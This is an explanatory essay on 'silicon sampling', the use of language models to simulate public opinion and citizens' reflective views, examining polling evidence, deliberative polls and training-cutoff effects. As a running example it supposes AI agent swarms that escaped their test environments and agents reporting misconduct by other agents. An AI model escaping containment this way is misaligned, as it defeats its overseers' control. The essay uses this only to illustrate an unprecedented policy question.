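# Simulated publics on new questions and on events after a model's training cutoff

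## What a simulated public is, and the argument against trusting it on new questions

A simulated public is a set of answers that a large language model gives in the roles of many different people, used to estimate a population's opinion. Each simulated respondent consists of a prompt describing a person and the answers the model gives in that person's place. The practice is also called silicon sampling. Companies sell it as a faster and cheaper substitute for surveys, and Mother Jones lists Qualtrics, a mainstay of the polling business, among the sellers. Some researchers also want to use simulated publics to estimate what people would think after studying an issue and discussing it. The main objection to this use is that the model has no record of human opinion to draw on for questions nobody has faced before.

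Results from the ordinary kind of simulation already appear in the news. On 19 March 2026 the American news site Axios published a short item about maternal health, which cited new "findings" that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The findings came from Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations with AI, and nobody had surveyed any people. Aaru was working for Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas. At first readers could learn that the findings were simulated only by following the links, according to *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, a New York Times essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht that The Straits Times reprinted. The amended story, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), still includes the finding but calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm", a change that the editor's note presents as an update.

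The client, Heartland Forward (2026), added to the confusion by announcing the results in a press release as the product of a simulation-based polling method "surveying general-population adults". Its summary sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals using demographic and behavioural data, but also claims that the approach avoids bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. It reports trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%. These figures are only two to three points above 50%, so a model error of that size would erase the majority that Axios cited. Weatherby and Recht report that Aaru also simulated the 2024 presidential election on its eve, and that Kamala Harris narrowly won in the simulation.

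### How to make a simulated public

The recipe is short. Someone writes a description of a person, adds a survey question with its answer options, and sends both to the model. A prompt might read:

> You are a 58-year-old woman in rural Arkansas. You finished high school, work as a cashier, go to church most Sundays and usually vote Republican. How much do you trust nurses as a source of information about pregnancy? Reply with one letter. A: a great deal. B: a fair amount. C: not much. D: not at all.

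A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Here it assigns one to each of the four letters, and the researcher either draws a letter at random in proportion to those probabilities or records the probabilities themselves. The researcher repeats this with the same question for thousands of descriptions, whose mix of ages, regions and parties should match the population's.

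Where the mix does not match, the researcher weights the answers, as pollsters do with real ones. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if simulated respondent *i* picks a given answer and 0 otherwise, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of that respondent. The estimated share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a country is split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, but 80% of a poll's respondents are Republicans and 20% are Democrats. If 60% of the Republicans and 30% of the Democrats favour a measure, the raw share in favour is 54%. Weighting lowers it to 45%, no longer a majority. Weights involve judgement in human polling too. Weatherby and Recht recall that Nate Cohn of The New York Times once gave five pollsters the same raw election data and got results that spread over five points. A human poll differs from a simulated one in that its *yᵢ* records something a person said.

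The number of simulated respondents therefore also matters little. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points because a different thousand would have answered somewhat differently. A simulation of a million respondents can shrink that margin almost to nothing, but the margin then shows only how precisely the run has measured the model's own tendencies. The larger sample does not reduce any systematic gap between the model and the population.

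Researchers differ over what to put in the description. The simplest version is a list of demographic traits, like the one above. Because such lists tend to yield biased and uniform answers, some teams first have a model write a life story that fits the traits. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) built the invented people in its experiments this way. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. Gallup has partnered with the start-up Simile to create 1,000 of them, and Ipsos is developing its own with Stanford University. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. The researcher trains the model further on a large file of survey questions and human answers, until the probabilities it assigns to the options come close to the shares of people who chose them.

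Two early results raised hopes for simulated publics. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the language model GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American election surveys and found that its answers closely followed the voting patterns of their subgroups. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built a simulated twin of each person from the transcript. The twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But in a 2023 paper described by Mother Jones, the political scientist James Bisbee showed that simulated data can match the average views of Democrats and Republicans without capturing their full range.

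The election surveys and the General Social Survey have asked many of their questions for decades, and a great deal of text about the answers was available for training models. Some questions lack this coverage. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's main training data contain little or nothing. A new question is one for which those data hold no record of how people answered. Questions about events after the cutoff are usually new, and a question about a long-familiar matter is also new if no pollster ever asked it. The data can also be out of date for an old question. An opinion shift is a change in how a population answers the same question between two dates, and a shift after the cutoff leaves the model with a record of what people used to think.

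### Why anyone would simulate reflection

Ordinary polls collect first thoughts. They count a considered position the same as an unformed opinion, which is an answer from someone who had no settled view before being asked. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes poll results as a snapshot of "raw" opinions that nobody has had to justify or examine. A reflective view is what a person would think after good information, discussion and time to consider.

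The two can differ considerably. In July 2026 the same maternal health campaign commissioned a poll of 1,001 real registered voters, and 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that the share rose to 86% after the voters heard some facts about maternal deaths, and that it rose 21 points among Republican women, one of the groups that had known least. But the campaign wants reform and its poll supplied the facts, so the voters heard only one side's material, and they didn't discuss it with anyone.

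The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss the issue in small groups. Fishkin calls the result the "considered judgement of the public". Revel and Pénigaud stress that this judgement is counterfactual, since the actual public has not deliberated and mostly never will. A few hundred people who did deliberate stand in for the public, and a simulation would replace those people too.

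The practical reason for doing so is cost. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the case in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). He points out that AI systems face an enormous number of small decisions that depend on values, such as what a chatbot should reply to someone who asks about abortion, and that technology companies mostly settle these among themselves. A reasonably representative panel of citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so nobody could convene one for each of millions of questions. Leike estimated that GPT-3.5 could simulate, for a dollar, a discussion that would take people dozens of hours.

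His procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions about values that a chatbot needs answered now.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of AI assistants, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate the participants, given those self-descriptions.
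4. When a new question comes up, have copies of the model deliberate in the roles of many different people, then combine their conclusions by compromise or by a vote.

Leike imagines a button beside each chatbot reply that would let a user dispute it by starting a simulated panel. The user could read the whole discussion or join in. Besides price, he sees the advantages that anyone could inspect the reasoning and that a simulated panel could consider private or highly technical material that is hard to put before ordinary citizens. He also acknowledges that people do not actually take part, that no one is accountable for the result, and that it is technically hard to simulate somebody changing their mind. He writes that important decisions should always involve real people.

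The other reason for simulating reflection is that some philosophical accounts of good values appeal to what people would endorse under better conditions than their own. The best known in AI safety is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposes in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* as a goal for a very advanced AI. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. No survey can measure this, because nobody meets the conditions. Leike offers his own scheme as a concrete step in that direction, but it is a modest one, because his simulated citizens are supposed to represent the values people hold today. When those values change, someone has to record new human deliberations.

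In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) simulate a citizens' assembly to change a model's preferences. For each choice between two outcomes, they draw a set of citizen profiles from census data, have each simulated citizen vote, and adjust the model towards the resulting vote shares. They prefer shares to a majority verdict because shares show how divided the assembly was.

Rountree and Gastil, two scholars of deliberation, make a more guarded case in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026). They want simulations to support human judgement, for instance by training the facilitators who run citizens' panels. Their other main example is an emergency. When Oregon convened a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July 2020, people had already been quarrelling over the pandemic for some time. A health official facing the next virus could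 have a simulated deliberation in minutes, showing the likely points of conflict, and could send a summary to the affected communities for comment within three days. The official would still be using the simulation on a situation that is partly new. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes another temptation for policymakers, which is to use simulations to see beforehand which arguments will emerge and which groups might align. It then tests this use against a real Korean deliberative poll.

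In a related family of proposals, each AI agent represents a particular real person. *Habermolt* (Low and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users who cannot be present all the time. Anthis and colleagues have an agent interview a person about the policy under discussion and then argue for that person among other agents. They hope this could let people contribute to far more discussions than they have time for. In their experiment with 746 participants, most people would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred having their own agent to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They call the method an amplifier of human input and advise against using it as a replacement. The argument below applies less to their agents, which start from what a real person has just said about the question, than to a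 simulated public, where nobody has said anything about it.

### The argument in four premises

Anthis and colleagues had their agents write rules for AI swarms, large groups of AI agents that work together, after incidents in which swarms escaped their test environments. One discussion, among agents that spoke for invented people, produced rules that resemble the legal protection of whistleblowers. Suppose a government wants to know whether the public would favour such rules on reflection, and no pollster has ever asked.

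1. Reflection matters most on unprecedented questions. Most adults have heard the arguments about the death penalty many times, and a weekend of discussion may add little to what they already think. Hardly anybody has a view about whistleblowing in AI swarms. What people say first will depend on the wording or on a passing association, so their first answer is a poor guide to what they would conclude, and it is here that a government has most to gain from learning their reflective view.

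2. On such questions a model must extrapolate beyond recorded human opinion. Its training data contain opinions about human whistleblowers, about automation and about the companies that build AI. They contain no record of how people answered this question, and still less of how they answered it after a weekend of discussion. Whatever the model produces in the role of the cashier from Arkansas, it has to assemble from neighbouring material.

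3. Extrapolation of this kind is unreliable. The neighbouring material may point the wrong way, and people's values may themselves change as they come to terms with the new situation. Some advocates of simulation share the worry. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), which explores simulation as a tool for more democratic societies, calls it an unsolved problem whether language models can represent the shift in values that a citizens' assembly might cause. Leike accepts that performance may always drop on questions unlike those in the training data.

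4. Without asking people, nobody can tell when the extrapolation has succeeded. A wrong answer in the cashier's voice reads as smoothly as a right one. To find out, a researcher has to put the question to real people and compare. The usual yardstick is the average absolute error, the mean distance in percentage points between simulated and human shares, ignoring sign: if the model gives three options 50, 30 and 20% and people give them 44, 33 and 23%, the errors are 6, 3 and 3 points and the average is 4. The cleanest comparison is a prospective test, in which the researcher fixes the model's predictions before the human answers exist. For reflective views the comparison needs people who have actually deliberated. Leike names agreement with a real citizens' panel as the measure closest to what he cares about, and also as the most expensive.

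The conclusion is that simulated publics cannot reveal reflective views where they are most wanted.

The argument depends on its fourth premise more than it may seem to. With only the first three, a defender could reply that an unreliable method is still worth having at a dollar a run, as long as one keeps the good results and throws out the bad ones. But according to the fourth premise, the only way to tell them apart is to consult the people the simulation was supposed to spare. This premise also clarifies what "cannot" means in the argument. A simulated public might reach exactly the conclusion that citizens would reach about whistleblowing in AI swarms, but the government would have no good reason to believe the result.

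## Whether reflection matters most where opinion is unformed

Research on survey answers suggests that a question's newness is often a poor guide to whether people have formed an opinion on it. The first premise, which contrasts the death penalty with AI swarms, is intuitive but equates new questions with questions on which people have no formed opinion.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, roughly two years apart, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen sides at random. Converse estimated that about 90% of members of Congress would have kept to their side.

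Perhaps people were simply changing their minds. But if opinions drift gradually, the middle interview should predict the last one better than the first interview does, and it didn't. Both predicted it equally well. Converse argued that only one plausible mixture of people produces this pattern: some hold a fixed view and the rest answer at random. If a share *s* of the public has a fixed view, the share on the same side both times is

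$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

With *s* at 20%, that makes 60%. The mixture fitted almost perfectly on one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that under a fifth of the electorate had real opinions on it. The mixture fitted less well on other questions, and for those he allowed for a small third group who had genuinely changed sides.

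Bad question wording might also explain the unstable answers, but Converse found that people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions. An explanation more charitable to respondents is that many people are torn. Someone may dislike bureaucracy but also remember cheap public electricity, and answer based on whichever comes to mind. Reflection would help that person too, by bringing both thoughts to mind at once.

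None of these questions was new, though. American politicians had fought over public power since before the war, and most voters still had no stable answer. Converse's evidence supports the claim that people can give a first answer without having a real opinion, but it doesn't support the idea that this happens mainly on new questions. He also found that people who care about one controversy often ignore the next, so whether an opinion is unformed depends on the person as well as the question. In *Belief systems today*, a review of Converse's legacy, Kinder (2006) adds that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction.

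The work of the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic is more closely linked to novelty. In one study, they offered gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet wins 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the one with the bigger prize higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced it lower.

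Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reports that preferences about public policy also depend on how people are asked. Respondents compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

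Slovic concludes that people often build a preference while answering, particularly when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. In a book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic stress that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals, and eventually succeeded in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People have had no such practice with a policy question they first saw a minute ago, which is the best psychological argument for the premise that reflection matters most where opinion is unformed.

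### What there is to reveal

Slovic thinks people largely form their preferences when asked for them, like the baseball umpire in a joke he repeats, who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. If this is true of opinions about AI swarms, the cashier from Arkansas has no view on them before being surveyed, so there is no existing view for a simulation to reproduce.

That conclusion is a little too quick, because a view that doesn't exist yet can be predictable. *Values and Preferences: Defining Preference Construction* distinguishes two senses in which a preference may be constructed. It may change with the context, or the person may work it out while answering. Somebody who multiplies 17 by 24 works the answer out on the spot, and still gets 408 however the question is asked. Prediction becomes difficult when the view depends heavily on how people arrive at it.

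A simulated public might be estimating any of three things. The cashier's *present answer* to the question about AI swarms is probably "not sure", and a survey can reveal it because that is already her state of mind. Her *first-thought answer* is what she would say if the interviewer pressed her, and the road safety result gives little reason to expect it to survive a change of question format. Her *reflective view* does not exist yet, because she has had no chance to form it.

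To "reveal" a reflective view can only mean to predict it, much as lawyers forecast a verdict before any juror has reached one. Their forecast can be right or wrong only because the trial's rules fix what evidence the jurors hear, who sits with them and how they vote. A claim about reflective views must likewise specify what briefing people receive, who they discuss it with and for how long. Without these details, a simulated result of 62% in favour gives a government very little to check.

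### How far people move when they deliberate

If the premise is right, people who deliberate should move further on new questions than on old ones. Stanford researchers and Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran two large online deliberative polls on fairly new subjects. The 2022 poll dealt with safety and governance in the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds, and the 2023 poll with generative AI. Both had randomly assigned control groups, who answered the surveys twice but received no briefing and joined no discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, compared these groups and also studied a 2021 deliberation at American colleges, which had no control group. They counted how often people answered "no opinion":

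| Subject | Participants who deliberated | "No opinion" before | "No opinion" after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse (71 questions) | 6,342 in 32 countries | 7.3% | 3.3% | 9.4% and 7.6% |
| Generative AI (44 questions) | 1,529 in 4 countries | 9.2% | 5.9% | 8.3% and 8.2% |
| Political reform, climate, economy (8 questions) | 617 in the United States | 14.0% | 3.2% | none |

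Deliberation clearly helps people form opinions. But before deliberating, people were most likely to lack an opinion on the oldest subjects, which doesn't fit the premise that opinion is least formed on new ones. The samples differ too much for this to be strong evidence, and the low share without an opinion on the metaverse may only mean that people will rate a proposal from 0 to 10 without having thought about it.

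A further measurement suggests that many participants changed their views. Goyal and colleagues took pairs of participants and checked whether the one who had liked a proposal better before still liked it better afterwards. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. In the control group, which answered the survey twice without deliberating, τ was 0.296 on the median metaverse question. This means about 65% of pairs kept their order, where chance would give 50%. Among those who deliberated, τ was 0.248, or about 62% of pairs. On generative AI, the shares were about 69% in the control group and 66% among those who deliberated. More pairs swapped with deliberation than without it on nearly every question, but the difference was small compared with the amount of swapping in the control group. Comparing only the before and after answers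 of people who deliberated would therefore attribute to reflection a lot of movement that would have occurred anyway.

Movement in the whole group is easier to interpret. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) re-examined four American deliberative polls covering 65 proposals, from tax and voting reform to the behaviour of chatbots. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberation can bring partisans closer on complex policy, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to identity. This makes sense if briefings and discussion work partly by supplying information. But even with more information, people may not converge. In the metaverse poll, opinions spread further apart on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% in the control group.

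Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans discuss the same proposals with chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. Individual answers moved by 1.30 points on generative AI and by 0.94 on the older political subjects. The premise predicts this pattern, but less stable answers would also show a larger average change. The shares of participants who said the conversation had changed their views were nearly equal, at 43.8% on generative AI and 44.0% on American politics.

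A smaller comparison also shows little sign that a policy's novelty affects how far views move. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies by text message. Support for the newest policy, live facial recognition by police, fell by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Support for requiring Medicaid recipients to work, a current form of an old argument about welfare, fell by almost the same amount, 0.33. Views on ending federal money for public broadcasting barely moved. With only three policies, the comparison can't settle much.

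### Why missing uncertainty does most harm here

Simulating a public is particularly difficult when many people have no view, because simulated respondents too rarely say so. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really* (September 2026) compared simulated answers with those of Pew's own survey panel. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and simulated respondents 4%, even though Pew's instructions had told the model that it was realistic for respondents not to know about some topics.

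The simulated respondents also answered too many factual questions correctly. Across 13 questions, people were right about half the time and simulated respondents about 80% of the time. Asked what the First Amendment guarantees, 52% of Americans picked freedom of the press, compared with 98% of simulated respondents. For the two regions where NATO's members are concentrated, the figures were 58% and 98%. The gap was smaller on who owns Greenland, at 63% and 82%. When the model simulated someone who didn't know an answer, it nearly always replied "not sure" rather than picking a wrong option, so the simulation included almost no misinformed people.

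The damage from missing uncertainty grows with the share of people who have no view. Take a question with the options favour, oppose and not sure. Let *u* be the percentage of people who are unsure and *v* the smaller percentage of simulated respondents who say they are. The "not sure" share is then wrong by *u* − *v* points, and the simulation has to spread the same number of points over the other two options, on behalf of people who hold neither position. The average absolute error is at least

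$$\frac{2(u-v)}{3}$$

With Pew's averages of 16% and 4%, this gives an error of 8 points. If half the public were unsure about AI swarms and the simulation still put that share at 4%, the error would be about 31 points, even if the model were exactly right about everyone who had an opinion. The 4% is an average, and a model may well give more unsure answers on an obscure subject, but it would have to give far more to match the public.

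Published polls often drop unsure respondents, which makes it harder to see how rarely simulated respondents are unsure. The human percentages then describe only people with opinions, while the simulated ones describe nearly everybody. This difference also matters for reflective views, because the two groups would start a deliberation with very different amounts to learn. A briefing on press freedom would teach something to nearly half of Pew's human panel but to almost nobody in the simulated one.

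### Old questions that people had answered wrongly

One problem for the premise is that opinion on old questions is often unformed. Another is that a view can be old, firm and badly mistaken. In the northern United States of the 1830s, whether to tolerate slavery in the South was already an old question. The Constitution protected slavery, and politicians and clergymen had familiar arguments for why the North should leave it alone. Converse estimated that the American Anti-Slavery Society, which quickly attracted 200,000 members, had enrolled between 3 and 4% of adults outside the South.

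In the same decade, steamboat boilers kept exploding, and Congress passed its first law to regulate them in 1838. Presumably few citizens had a settled opinion on boiler inspection. Taken literally, the premise implies that reflection mattered more for boiler inspection than for slavery, at a time when more than two million Americans were enslaved.

A defender could answer that "matters" refers only to the distance between what people say at first and what they would conclude on reflection. Slavery is still a problem for the premise on that reading, if one believes that Northerners would have changed their minds after listening long enough to people who had escaped from it. That might have taken much longer than a weekend, but the length of reflection is part of the specification, and the ideal of a reflective view does not limit it to two days.

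Converse suspected that many Northerners, even in the 1850s, were only dimly aware of the controversy over slavery, so some who seemed to accept slavery may have had no opinion about it. That can't be the whole explanation, since plenty of educated people defended slavery at length. A language model trained on the newspapers and sermons of 1835 would have had ample material on the question and would have fluently reproduced their tolerance of slavery, but that material contained few of the conclusions people eventually reached through reflection. On some subjects, even a large record of what people have said can be far from their reflective view.

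### New cases and old principles

People can also have some basis for answering a new question. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described moral thinking as starting from confident judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem to explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, people revise one or the other, and they continue until all their principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the wider version of the method, people also consider rival theories and what they know about how the world works.

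Suppose the cashier believes that a nurse who reports dangerous practices at her hospital should keep her job. This belief rests on the principle that nobody should suffer for reporting serious harm in good faith. The same principle seems to cover an AI agent that reports misconduct by the rest of its swarm, and the agents in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues produced rules resembling whistleblower protection. If applying this principle were all the question required, only its vocabulary would be new, and a first answer might be quite a good guide to the considered one.

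The principle has two purposes, to expose hidden harm and to protect a person with a family to support from revenge. The first applies to AI swarms too. It is much less clear that the second does, as an agent may have nothing to lose from being switched off. A faulty agent could also file ten thousand false reports in an afternoon. The cashier now has to decide whether good faith is enough, whether someone should verify reports first, and perhaps whether she ever wanted to protect nurses mainly for their own sake. These questions need real reflection, which may also change what she thinks about hospitals.

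Some new questions leave people more to work out than others. A tax on a product that came out last year raises few difficulties that older taxes don't. Questions are harder when familiar principles conflict, or when a principle assumes something that is no longer true. Survey researchers may have no recorded answers to either sort, but only the hard questions fit the premise that people's existing convictions give them little help.

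### Whether there is a single reflective view

Both objections assume that a person has a single reflective view, which a good enough process would reach. Some philosophers doubt this, and they criticize ideal-advisor accounts, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of yourself would want for you.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that the ideal advisor's task is impossible, because comparing the lives open to you requires knowing what each is like from the inside. Some lives include not knowing about the others, like that of someone in a closed religious community who has never seriously considered leaving. An advisor who remembers city life can't experience life in the community as its members do. Making the advisor forget each life before trying the next doesn't solve the problem, because the advisor must then remember all of them at once to compare them, and the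 result may depend on how the memories return.

Connie Rosati similarly argued in 1995 that so much vivid experience would change the advisor's character, and could change it in different ways. That makes it unclear why the advisor's wishes should have any authority over the original person. These arguments are strongest against ideals that assume nearly complete knowledge, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A deliberative poll involves much less, only some balanced briefing and a few hours of discussion. But a modest version of the worry remains, because somebody must choose the briefing and participants are assigned to groups by chance.

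Goyal and colleagues rated statements made in the 2021 college deliberation from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support). When a room's average rating was one point higher, its average opinion moved 1.60 points further toward support on a 0-to-10 scale. Among participants who had said nothing on the topic, the figure was 1.19. The researchers could not show that the discussion caused the shift, since people may have already been changing their minds and spoken accordingly. Still, it seems that the same student could have reached a different considered opinion in another room.

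Results for whole populations may be steadier. Before a group discussion, Li and colleagues had some participants watch an unrelated video, others write down their thoughts alone, and the rest talk to a chatbot that asked questions without taking sides. At this stage, 17% of the video watchers changed their rating, compared with 23% of the writers and 30% of those who used the chatbot. After the discussion, the total amount of change was about the same in all three conditions, and average opinion had moved in the same direction. However, the conditions were not very different, because everyone had read the same introduction to the policy.

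This fits a position that Revel and Pénigaud take from democratic theory. They hold that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. They add that some representations of it are still reasonable, because they respond to what people think and remain open to correction. On this view, a simulation could at best estimate the result of one specific procedure, such as a Stanford-style deliberative poll with a given briefing.

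### What remains of the premise

The claim that reflection matters most where opinion is unformed is too strong. Opinions about slavery were already formed, and reflection mattered at least as much there. The deliberation data give only weak signs that people change their views more on new subjects. "Unprecedented" is also the wrong word for questions on which opinion is unformed, since Converse found that people gave answers with no real opinion behind them on disputes that were decades old, and principles about nurses can answer part of a new question about machines.

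A weaker premise still holds. When many people have no stable answer to a question, their first answers are a poor guide to what they would conclude after a stated process of reflection. Unprecedented questions are often of this kind, and the whistleblowing question almost certainly is. This premise does not support the conclusion that simulated publics fail exactly where reflection is most valuable, but it covers a large class of questions on which a government would want to know the reflective view. Before running any simulation, the government can check whether opinion is stable by asking a few hundred real people the question twice, a month apart, and counting how many are unsure or change sides.

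## How a model extrapolates to a question it has not met

The second premise is that a model must go beyond recorded human opinion to answer an unprecedented question. This is nearly true by definition. But the question can differ slightly or greatly from those on record, and the model may extrapolate in ways that have little to do with how people form opinions.

### Four ways a question can be new

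Sometimes only a question's wording is new. Suppose a pollster asks whether adults who can work should have to prove that they work 20 hours a week to get public health insurance. Perhaps nobody has been asked that exact question, but Americans have answered many others about work requirements for Medicaid, so the model has to extrapolate little. The main risk is that the new wording changes people's answers, as in the road safety experiment, or the model's.

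Models can be sensitive even to changes that should not matter, such as the order in which a person's traits are listed. In a working draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of 200 people and shuffled the order of the traits 100 times. On a question about abortion after rape or incest or to save the mother's life, simulated support ranged from 21% to 41%. The range exceeded ten points on 13 of the 30 policy questions. Some of this spread would appear even if the order stayed the same, because the model's answers are partly random.

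A second possibility is that pollsters have asked about related issues but not the issue itself. The polling company Verasight included a question about zoning in a test of simulated polls. A model's training data contain opinions about rents, local government and new buildings next door, along with the arguments of people who care about zoning. But the data may not show how ordinary residents weigh these considerations.

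A question can also be new because it concerns an event after the training cutoff, as Pew's questions about Iran did. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the company trained Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Pew's study, on data up to August 2025. That data can show what Americans used to think of Iran, but not what happened later or how party leaders and television presenters explained it to their audiences.

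Finally, people may lack settled concepts for a topic, as with whistleblowing in AI swarms. Before the cashier from Arkansas can say whether an AI agent deserves protection, she has to decide what would count as harming one. In the other three cases, people have answers that are missing from the training data, but here most people have no stable answer to record. The data contain plenty of related material, but people have to decide which of it is relevant as part of forming an answer.

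A question can be new in several of these ways at once. If an AI swarm escaped from a test next month and a pollster asked about whistleblowing, the question would concern a recent event and involve concepts that are not yet settled.

### Why the training cutoff is not a sharp line

An event can fall after one of a model's cutoffs and before another. Anthropic's *models overview* gives two for each model: the "training data cutoff", when the data end, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For one model, the reliable date is August 2025 and the data end in January 2026. For another, the dates are February and July 2025. The training data may contain little about an event between the two dates.

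The quality of a model's answers can drop at more than one date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which answer quality dropped abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 fits only the second drop. The model also declined to answer nearly half the questions from the middle period, so some of the first drop may reflect training to be cautious rather than missing data.

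Pęzik and colleagues found a single drop for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff they say OpenAI declared. When they asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021.

*Dated Data* (2024) traced mismatches between models' stated and effective cutoffs to the large amount of old text in recent collections of web pages and to the difficulty of removing duplicates from the data. A document that changes over time may appear in many old copies and only a few new ones. The effective cutoff can therefore differ from one source to another within the same model.

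A model's effective cutoff is probably earlier for public opinion than for events. News of an event appears within hours, but pollsters need days or weeks to ask about it, and people keep writing about what the public thought for years. If an event happened in the last few months before the cutoff, the training data could cover it extensively but contain almost nothing on how people judged it.

An answer can be out of date without any sign of it. In one test, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, about the level of lead in factory workers' blood. The model based its guidance on limits that were older and less protective than one the European Union had set in February 2024, and its answer included no caveat about whether the information was current.

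### Three parts of one error

A simulation meant to estimate a reflective view can go wrong in three places. For a given question *q*, let *m* be the simulated share in favour, *p(c)* the share of people in favour at the training cutoff, *p(t)* the share in favour now, and *r* the share after a stated process of reflection. Then

$$m - r = [m - p(c)] + [p(c) - p(t)] + [p(t) - r]$$

The first bracket is the transfer error, the amount by which the model misjudges opinion as it stood when the data ended. The second is the opinion shift since then. The third is the effect of reflection with its sign reversed, because it subtracts the considered share from the present share. The formula is an identity, since the middle terms cancel, but it separates problems that require different evidence.

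Take an invented example. A simulation puts support for a rule at 60%. At the cutoff, 50% of people would have supported it. Only 42% do now, after a scandal, but 55% would after a weekend of briefing and discussion:

| Part of the error | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | 60 − 50 | +10 |
| Opinion shift | 50 − 42 | +8 |
| Effect of reflection | 42 − 55 | −13 |
| Total | 60 − 55 | +5 |

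The simulation's total error is 5 points because much larger errors happen to offset each other. A government that compared the simulation with a deliberative poll would see only the total and might conclude that the method works. On the next question, the errors might all go in the same direction and add up to 31 points.

Improving the simulation can also increase the total error. If researchers removed the transfer error, the simulated share would fall to 50%, 5 points below the reflective view. If they then supplied recent news and the model tracked the opinion shift perfectly, the share would fall to 42%, which would match an ordinary poll but miss the reflective view by 13 points. Accuracy about present opinion is therefore poor evidence of accuracy about the reflective view, unless reflection changes opinion little.

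If an event had not happened by the cutoff, nobody had an opinion about it then, so *p(c)* can only mean what people would have said about a hypothetical description of it. People may respond differently to a hypothetical war than to a real one. In such cases it is better to merge the first two brackets into a single gap, *m* − *p(t)*, which is 18 points in the example. An ordinary poll can measure that gap.

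The opinion shift and the effect of reflection are even harder to separate when people have not formed an opinion. If their answers depend heavily on the format of the question, there is no single *p(t)*, and a change in wording alters how many points are attributed to each effect.

Researchers have run deliberative polls on only a small fraction of the questions that ordinary pollsters ask, so the training data lack a record of *r* even for most old questions. A model simulating Americans' reflective view on a familiar point of tax policy will therefore usually have to extrapolate too. A new question adds uncertainty about what people think before they deliberate.

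### Similar sentences, party labels and typical people

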